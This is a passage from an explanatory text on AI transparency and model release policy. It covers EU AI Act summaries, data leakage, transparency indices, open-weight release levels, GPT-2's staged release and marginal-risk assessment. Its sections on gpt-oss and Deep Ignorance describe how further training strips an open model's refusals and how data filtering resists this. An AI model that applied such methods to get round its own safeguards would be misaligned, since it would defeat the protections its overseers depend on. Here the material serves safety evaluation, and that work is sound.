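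The technical documentation is the most detailed of the three and covers the model's architecture and size, the training process, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used. Suppliers of open-source models must prepare it and the information for other companies only if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the summary, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

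In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the summary, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". Suppliers give the general size and type of the data and describe its sources, such as public datasets, websites, users and other AI models. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that licensed data needs less detail. The supplier must post the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market. Suppliers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 and may leave gaps they can justify.

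The early summaries are not very good. AIAL, a research group on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, looked for them when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The researchers concluded that most suppliers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of the obligation. AIAL's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. If each summary covers one model, about two-thirds had a summary at both dates, so there is little sign that enforcement raised the share. Both counts are preliminary and may omit some summaries.

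The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. It can also fine a supplier up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, warns that the form was less simple than its heading, "Simple request for information", suggests.

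### Reproducing a result

A complete file can still contain a wrong number. Open science addresses this through *reproducibility*, in which another team uses the same data and code to see whether it gets the same result.

Checklists are the usual way to encourage such documentation. NeurIPS asks authors whether they have described their experiments well enough for others to reproduce the main results, provided data and code, and reported how they divided the data between training and testing, how much the results vary between runs, and what computing power they used. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and give a reason. They can answer no and still have the paper accepted. This flexibility is sensible for a hospital that cannot publish its patients' records, but a team can also answer no simply because its code is untidy.

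Almost no one outside the companies that make large models could repeat their training, even with the training code. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that developers release most models without that code. Outsiders can more easily repeat the tests, provided the team publishes the test code, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and the model's answers. If the model is available only through a company's online service, the team should also record the model's version and the test date, because the company may later change or withdraw it.

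### How data leakage inflates a score

*Data leakage* occurs when information from the test reaches the training data. The test score then partly measures memory, and the model does worse on new cases than it did on the test.

Information from the test set can leak into training even when no image is in both sets. Suppose a hospital has five X-rays from each of 1,000 patients, and a team randomly puts 80% of the images into the training set and 20% into the test set. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other four images are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. For the other 99.8% of test images, the model has been trained on at least one image of the same patient. It may recognise a metal pin or the shape of a bone and repeat the diagnosis it learned. If the model is right for 95% of familiar patients and 80% of new ones, the team will report an accuracy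 of about 95%, but the next hospital to use it will get about 80%. The team can prevent this by putting all of a patient's images in the same set.

With language models, leakage is often partial. For example, model A's training data might include a website with 300 of a test's 1,000 questions, while model B's training data includes none of them.

| Questions | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
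|---|---|---|---|
| In model A's training data | 300 | 285 (95%) | 195 (65%) |
| New to both models | 700 | 420 (60%) | 455 (65%) |
| All | 1,000 | 705 (70.5%) | 650 (65%) |

Model A appears to lead by 5.5 points, but it is 5 points behind on the questions that were new to both models. Dropping the 300 questions corrects the comparison but makes the test smaller and less precise. Finding those questions requires searching the training data, which usually only the developer has. A search for identical text will also miss translations and paraphrases.

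In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their later running list reached 30 fields and 648 papers. These counts include only errors that somebody looked for and found, so they do not show how common leakage is or whether it is increasing.

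Several papers on predicting civil war had claimed that complex machine learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in these papers, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Without the data and code, they could not have found the errors, and the false claims would have stood. This is probably the best argument for the open science part of the 2017 demands.

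In 2024 Kapoor and 18 other researchers wrote *REFORMS*, a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. The questions cover how they kept training and test data apart, how they dealt with duplicates and related cases, and why each input would legitimately be available when the model makes a prediction. A team can answer them even when it cannot share the data. A reviewer of the X-ray study would have spotted the problem if the team had included one accurate sentence about how it divided the images.

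Few developers of commercial language models let others check how much their training data overlaps with the test data. In *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that nine of the 30 developers they examined either published figures on overlap or released training data that let others measure it.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that make foundation models, the large models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing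 how much computing power its final training run used and another for publishing a policy to protect whistleblowers.

The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data, so no company's customers can rule out the kind of error shown in the worked example.

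| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies filed reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | 7 companies filed reports; researchers compiled 6 |

The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in method. The researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and had to compile reports for firms that did not file their own. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6 and Amazon 2, which could easily be due to the new indicators. The falls of 29 points at Meta and 37 at Mistral are harder to attribute to the method. There were also clear reversals, such as at AI21 Labs, which disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although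 it still had one of the highest scores.

The index counts what a company discloses, and *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026) points out that a company can score well with a poor model. Letting people download a model does not guarantee that it is documented. Among companies that do so, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

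Customers seem to make more difference to how much a company discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points as the others for disclosing their data, computing power and other resources. This may be because business customers can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers, but with only four companies in the group, the difference might have other causes.

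The Hiroshima reporting framework is less demanding. The OECD launched it in February 2025 so that organisations could report voluntarily on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code. Twenty-four organisations had filed reports when the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters issued its guideline on 19 December 2025, and a 25th report appeared ten days later. By 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports. Sixteen of the 35 new ones came from organisations that had reported before, so about 44 organisations had reported in total. OECD (2026) recorded in May that Amazon and Mistral had pledged to use the new version of the form, but neither had a new report on the November list.

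The OECD publishes the reports without reviewing or verifying them, and filing one does not certify that an organisation complies with the code. Organisations that have filed include Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in Korea. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, credits the version launched in May 2026 with structured questions and separate ones for developers and users of models, but objects that a company could describe its risk management process without naming a single risk or saying how it reduces one. The study recommends making companies link each precaution to a risk. This would help readers more than another 35 reports like the current ones, because readers could then ask whether a precaution works.

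### Trade secrets and vetted auditors

Companies usually cite trade secrets when they decline to disclose more, and the Japanese texts have always allowed this. In 2017, the Conference toward AI Network Society did not ask for algorithms, source code or training data. Under the 2025 guideline, developers are at least expected to discuss requests for training data and to show the websites and other information on which an output is based. But the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters asked for transparency only where it is "necessary and technically feasible", and a developer could use those words to justify most refusals.

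Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A company may spend years learning which data makes a model better, and a competitor could copy the published method in weeks. If that happened routinely, fewer companies would pay for the work. Training data may also contain personal information or licensed material that the developer has no right to publish. Test questions need protection too, because if anyone can download them, they will probably end up in the next model's training data.

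Secrecy also protects companies from lawsuits, because authors cannot easily sue over copying they cannot see. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. The risk of such settlements gives developers a strong motive to say little about their data, but it is a poor reason for regulators to allow secrecy. IBM's score also suggests that companies could disclose much more and stay in business. But IBM may have less to lose, since its models are not among the most capable and competitors have less reason to copy them.

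Many of these conflicts disappear if the developer shows the secret to a vetted auditor instead of the public. Overlap between training and test data is a good candidate:

1. The auditor publishes the search method in advance, including what will count as a match.
2. The auditor takes the secret test questions to a computer that the developer controls and that has no outside connection.
3. The auditor searches the training data for the questions, and wipes the questions from the computer afterwards.
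4. The auditor publishes the number of matches and the score without them.

The developer keeps its data, the test stays usable, and the public gets a number it can compare across companies. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The main objection is that the public has to trust the auditor. A developer that pays for an audit can choose an undemanding firm, and one that controls access can limit what the auditor sees, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the July attack. Vetting can also exclude capable critics, depending on who does it. Nor does an audit meet every need. A novelist who wants to know whether her books are in the data cannot learn this from a figure for overlap with a mathematics test. She would need to search for a title, which a developer could allow without publishing the whole collection.

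Auditors would be more trustworthy if a regulator or a common fund paid them and if their reports listed every request the developer refused. The AI Office is best placed to start, because it can already demand documentation without the developer's invitation. Its staff will still need time and skill to read what they receive.

A university group has a much weaker claim to secrecy than a company. It may need to protect its volunteers' privacy and respect the licences on its data, but it can publish nearly everything else in the file, including the code that split the data and any disappointing results.

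## Deciding what to publish and what to release

A documentation file describes a model but does not let anyone run it. The group with the form-filling agent also has to decide whether to share the agent itself. If it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, because people who have downloaded them can keep, copy and alter them.

The Advisory Board expected open science to make AI safer and never weighed that benefit against the risk of misuse. Most of the argument since has been about whether to publish model weights, because they are the most useful thing to release, both for honest researchers and for everyone else, including people who would misuse them.

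### From a paper to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from a system that nobody outside the developer can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone can download. The table lists an adapted version of these levels, plus the option of publishing only a paper.

| Option | What outsiders can do | Can the developer reverse it? |
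|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Read the method and results, and try to repeat the work | No, but readers need their own data, skill and computing power |
| Hosted model | Type inputs into a website and read the outputs | Yes, by blocking a user, changing the model or closing the site |
| Programming interface (API) | Connect their own software, and sometimes train the model further on the developer's servers | Yes |
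| Vetted download | Run and study the weights, if the developer approves them | Only partly: the developer can end the agreement but cannot check that everyone has deleted their copies |
| Public download | Run, study and alter the weights | No |
| Full release | The same, and rebuild the model from its data and code | No |

A developer can also *stage* a release by moving down the table over several months and studying what happens at each step. Vetting works at any level where the developer can choose its users, but it is much weaker for downloads, since one approved person can pass the files to others. Staging can also fail if someone leaks the files. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

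A team can decide separately whether to release each part of a project. Solaiman distinguishes the parts that help outsiders assess a model's risks, such as test results and descriptions of the data, from those that help them rebuild it, such as training code. The categories overlap, because outsiders may need the full training data both to assess the risks and to rebuild the model. But a team worried about misuse can usually publish its test results long before it decides whether to release the weights.

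The form-filling group could publish a paper and its test code, host the agent on a website for a few months, and release the weights only if it sees no serious attempts at fraud. This order leaves the irreversible step until last. The drawback is that people would have to send their personal details through the university's server. With the weights, a charity could run the agent on its own computers and keep those details private.

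### Why openness helps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful account of what people gain from open weights. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish open models, but the paper qualifies nearly every benefit it claims.

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that a hosted one does not allow. Research on a model's internal workings usually needs the weights, and some studies, such as simulations of how people behave badly online, need a model without the developer's safety filters. Outside scrutiny has often revealed problems that developers missed. Open weights also help with replication, because companies regularly retire their hosted models. But studying where a model's biases came from also requires the training data.

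Wider access also saves money. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. A group that downloads the models can adapt them to a neglected language for a tiny fraction of that.

The argument about power is that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for everyone who depends on it. Solaiman adds that large AI companies are often based in Western countries and may impose their values on users elsewhere. With open weights, other people can make different choices. Many altered versions may also protect society from a single fault that affects every product at once, though less so if most of the versions descend from the same few models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power.

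### Why openness can do harm

The main objection to publishing weights is that the developer can no longer respond to misuse. With a hosted model, the developer can see suspicious requests and close an account, but it normally sees nothing when somebody runs the model on their own computer. Users can also train away the safeguards, so a model's refusals at release are poor evidence of what it will refuse a month later. Closed models are safer in this respect, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that people have also undone safeguards on hosted models that customers can train further.

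Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, is more concerned with competition between developers. Suppose the leading developer is eight months ahead of its rivals and needs five months to apply a safety method to an advanced system. It can finish the work and still be ahead. If publishing its source code and scientific results has cut its lead to two months, it would lose the race by doing the same work. Openness could therefore make winning incompatible with any safety method that causes a delay or limits performance.

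Bostrom thinks the short-term effects of openness are mostly good, and that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is plausibly good in the long run too. Whether openness about source code and science is good in the long run may depend on whose interests count. People alive today could gain a lot from faster progress, for example through new medicines, while future generations have more reason to care that progress is safe than that it is fast.

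The racing argument applies mainly to the few leading developers. A university group that publishes a form-filling agent hardly affects the race between them, so it should concentrate on the risk of misuse.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI carried out the first large test of a cautious release in 2019. Its language model GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. OpenAI trained four versions of different sizes, measured by the number of weights (also called parameters), and released the smallest first.

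| Month in 2019 | Size of the model released | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of a report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code for a detector |

During these nine months, four universities and institutes studied the unreleased versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the institutions' findings and OpenAI's.

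Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories written by GPT-2 and hand-picked for readability. People rated stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This was useful evidence for the final release, because it suggested that releasing the largest version would add less risk than the previous release had.

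OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. But if one post in 100 on a website came from GPT-2, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post, it would correctly flag 95 of every 10,000 posts and wrongly flag 495 written by people. A simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76% after the researchers trained GPT-2 further on product reviews.

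OpenAI also watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but very few plans, mostly from people who did not understand the technology well. It could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

Other people built similar models before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2. A student in Munich replicated it and, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish his version. Two others at Brown University published a similar model in August, about three months before OpenAI released its largest version, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far such projects had got.

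The lack of misuse does not show that staging worked, because GPT-2 might have done little harm even if OpenAI had released everything in February. The model still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently. The staged release did give researchers time to build detectors and measure how believable the text was. It also showed that vetted access is slow, because OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each partner and concluded that no single agreement would suit them all.

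### Measuring marginal risk

A model can give dangerous information that is also on Wikipedia. The *marginal risk* of a release is the extra risk it creates compared with what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it.

Suppose a university team has trained a model on biology papers to help laboratories work out why an experiment failed. The team wants to publish the weights but worries that the model could help somebody produce a dangerous pathogen. The team could go through the steps as follows (the numbers are invented).

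1. **Identify the threat.** The team has to say who might misuse the model, with what resources and for which task. It chooses a small group with some university biology, because a state laboratory already has its own experts.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** The same people can already use textbooks, search engines and other open-weight models. The team tests the best of those models on the same questions as its own.
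3. **Describe the existing defences.** Laboratories restrict access to pathogens, and many companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for. The team asks which of these would still stop someone who had good written advice.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The team runs a trial in which beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Of 40 people with only the internet, 4 succeed. Of 40 who also have an existing open-weight model, 6 succeed. Of 40 who have the new model instead, 7 succeed.
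5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** DNA suppliers could tighten their checks, and the model might help vaccine researchers. But developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than correcting a piece of software.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The harmless task may be a poor guide to the dangerous one. Somebody might also connect the model to a search tool or train it further, and the trial included neither.

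The trial is too small to show that the new model adds little risk. The success rate was 15% with the existing model and 17.5% with the new one, but with 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 points lower to 19 points higher. That range includes a doubling of the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 15% to 20%, the team would need around 900 people in each group, which very few universities could afford. The team should not publish the weights on this evidence. It could offer the model to vetted laboratories through a hosted service while it, or a better-funded body, collects more data.

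The measured increase in risk also depends on the baseline. The new model adds 7.5 points to the success rate compared with the internet alone, but only 2.5 compared with the latest open model. If every developer used the latest open model as the baseline, ten releases that each added 2.5 points would raise the success rate from 15% to 40%, even though each release would pass the test. A team should therefore also limit the total increase in risk since a fixed date.

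Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found only one complete. None of the other six showed by itself that open models increase the danger, though their conclusions may still be correct. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made these much easier to produce and a ban could not remove existing copies.

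The conclusion on software flaws shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Those attacks may have involved tasks other than finding flaws, but a developer today could not rely on the 2024 answer.

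The method also does not account for the benefits of a release or what is lost by withholding a useful model, and it cannot address dangers that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers had usually tested whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests. Such tests measure the published version, but a determined attacker would alter the model before using it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI instead trained harmful versions of the larger one to see how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

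They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in either biology or hacking. They compared these versions with three leading open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

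Removing the refusals barely affected the model's other abilities. This is a strong reason not to count refusals as a lasting safeguard in any open-weight model.

In biology, the altered model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model with web access.

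The hacking version hardly improved. On simulated company networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

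OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do. The researchers did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so those models were probably more dangerous than their scores indicated, and gpt-oss probably added less than the comparison indicated.

Other limitations point the opposite way. The training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and another team might have got better performance from the model. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks. OpenAI also used its own judgment of o3 as the ceiling, although it had an interest in the result. Few outsiders could repeat the study, since it relied on OpenAI's most effective training methods and a very large budget.

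The reassuring result for hacking dates from 2025 and may not hold for later models. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that a series of releases could reach it without any single release looking like a big step.

### Filtering the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to prevent a model from acquiring that knowledge. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute.

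Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each training document for words connected with biological threats. Documents with at least two of these words could then go to a small AI classifier, which decided whether to keep them. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed all of these documents, which made up between 8% and 9.4% of the collection at different stages of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

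They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used public questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could get 46% of these questions right just by choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by random guessing. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options side by side.

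On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but on general subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid one of those added safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models.

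OpenAI had also tried filtering, with a weaker result. It had roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training set, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological abilities. The two results are compatible, because a model trained on half as many papers about a subject can still learn it. A developer that wants to prevent this has to remove nearly all the data on that subject.

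Filtering has a serious weakness, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that an added safeguard helped against this, but no defence they tested worked when an attacker combined new documents with further training. They argue that a person who can find the documents may not need the model much. That is reasonable when the person needs a single fact, but less so when the model can combine hundreds of papers.

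The experiments also covered only small models that were not competitive for their size. Three hundred million tokens is not much for a well-funded attacker, and the researchers' own attacks took less than a day on two processors. Getting the text might be harder, since the question set and its collection of documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has shown how the method works for hacking, where the dangerous knowledge is much the same as ordinary programming knowledge.

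For the hypothetical biology team, filtering the training data could be a good option if it removes what a weapon-maker would need and leaves what a hospital laboratory needs. The team would have to decide before training, since it cannot filter data the model has already learned.

### How much time withholding buys

A developer that keeps its weights private can delay public access to a model of that capability, but cannot stop others from publishing an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months.

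The lag appears to be longer for hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put it at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks alone. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

These estimates depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers may overstate it, because they often run open models through outside hosting companies that can make the models perform worse. Averages also don't show how soon a particular model catches up. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb calculated that one open model, GLM-5.2, had matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, although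 the best closed model at the time was well ahead of both.

To see whether the delay is useful, suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws and shares it only with defenders. In this invented timeline, the defenders need three weeks to get access, two to find and confirm a serious flaw in a widely used program, and three to write and test a repair. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the repair.

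| Who installs the repair | Time to prepare it | Time to install it | Total | Done in 4 months (17 weeks)? | Done in 6 months (26 weeks)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service that updates continuously | 8 weeks | 1 week | 9 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Company that updates four times a year | 8 weeks | 13 weeks | 21 weeks | No | Yes |
| Hospital whose medical devices need new approval | 8 weeks | 40 weeks | 48 weeks | No | No |

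The company could meet the shorter deadline by installing the repair outside its usual schedule. The hospital would need some other protection, such as disconnecting the devices from the internet. Withholding therefore helps most where software changes quickly and less where equipment is old. Four months would not be long enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

The calculation is optimistic in some ways. The model might find a thousand flaws at once in a program maintained by three volunteers. Attackers can study a published repair to learn what it fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed it. They may also steal the private model or get round its safeguards instead of waiting for an open one. But the delay would probably grow if the leading open developers also began to hold back models, as some did in the autumn of 2026.

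### What governments and developers have chosen

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless a system is high-risk, falls under the Act's prohibitions, or is covered by the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Article 53 exempts suppliers of open-source general-purpose models from much of the documentation described earlier, but only if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model.

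The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a model that poses systemic risk loses the exception in Article 53. This threshold is sensible for general models but could miss a specialised one. The biology team's model would need far less computing power, so it would fall below the threshold however dangerous its knowledge.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said that whether to release an open model was fundamentally up to the developer, and that the US government should create a supportive environment for such models. It wanted American open models to become standards in business and research around the world.

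Chinese companies have been much more successful at this. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls their models the global default for open weights, and attributes this mainly to price and partly to state subsidies. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, proposes protecting US developers from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation is the best part of the proposal, because neither the American plan nor the European exception requires one before an ordinary open release.

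China's position began to change in October 2026, when two ministries proposed controls on the export of advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the draft's technical thresholds, which include 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion weights, and a top-ten place worldwide on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so they would mainly restrict releases that a developer cannot reverse. The public consultation ran until 15 November.

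After the proposal, several Chinese developers began to restrict what they released. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models, according to Ding and Anderson. If the companies made these reductions only by training the models to refuse or perform badly, the results from gpt-oss suggest that a skilled user could reverse much of the change. Z.ai had taken another approach with GLM-5.3 in August, before the proposal. It reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. This gives defenders some time even when the developer intends to publish.

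Two American companies restricted their strongest closed models in 2026. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September, but it says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from the model's other skills, but it depends on the refusals working. Anthropic's approach depends less on refusals and more on choosing the right organisations. It also leaves a private company to decide who gets access, and a hospital or volunteer programmer who is not selected gets no direct help from the model.

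Both companies can widen or narrow access later, which is the main advantage of a hosted release. Neither approach requires a general ban on open models, and Anthropic joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans in July (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). A ban would also face legal problems in the United States, where it is unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech whether or not it does.

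Export controls are limited because a developer no longer controls a model's weights once it has published them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work only at certain chokepoints. A research group that builds on Chinese models would therefore keep the weights it already has if new rules were introduced. It should save a copy of the exact version it uses and avoid designing a project that depends on getting the next one.

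## Warning of danger, and whether codes change conduct

A developer deciding whether to release a model can weigh only the risks it knows about. Sometimes only a few engineers know that a test went wrong, and their manager would rather not pursue it. Under professional codes, these engineers should speak up, but a learned society can do little for a member who loses a job for following its code.

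### The duty to warn in three codes

The broadest duty to warn is in Article 7 of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence guidelines, under which a member who identifies a potential danger must see that a warning is "effectively communicated to all of society". In its 2018 code, the ACM tells computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If their leaders do not act, they may need to "blow the whistle", though the ACM adds that careless reports can also do harm. In the 2020 IEEE code, members promise to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public or the environment, but the code does not specify whom to tell.

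The ACM's approach is usually safer. If a researcher finds an easy way to remove a model's safeguards, a public warning also alerts attackers, while a private report gives the developer time to fix the fault. The ACM's approach works badly when the leaders are the problem, or when people are in immediate danger.

The JSAI also declared that people who discover and report misuse of AI shall suffer "no loss". This wording does not cover a member who reports an unsafe training run that involves no misuse. The society also does not employ its members and cannot stop a company from dismissing them. IEEE members promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation of the code, and this promise binds any manager who belongs to IEEE.

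### Four ways to raise a concern

A researcher would normally try these steps in order, because each is harder to undo than the one before.

1. Report the problem in writing inside the organisation, to a manager or through an anonymous channel. This reaches the people who can fix it fastest, but they may ignore the report or work out who sent it.
2. Tell a regulator. It may be able to demand records that the researcher could never lawfully take home, but it may also have no power over the problem, or take months to reply.
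3. Make a public statement. This can protect people whom nobody else has warned. It can also break a confidentiality agreement, and it should describe the danger without explaining how to exploit it.
4. Resign. This ends the researcher's part in the work and may attract attention, but it also ends access to the evidence. Duties of confidentiality usually continue.

Someone who believes that lives are at immediate risk should go straight to the authorities.

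Leaving an AI company can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees who raise objections while staying may also be at risk. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

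### What the law protects

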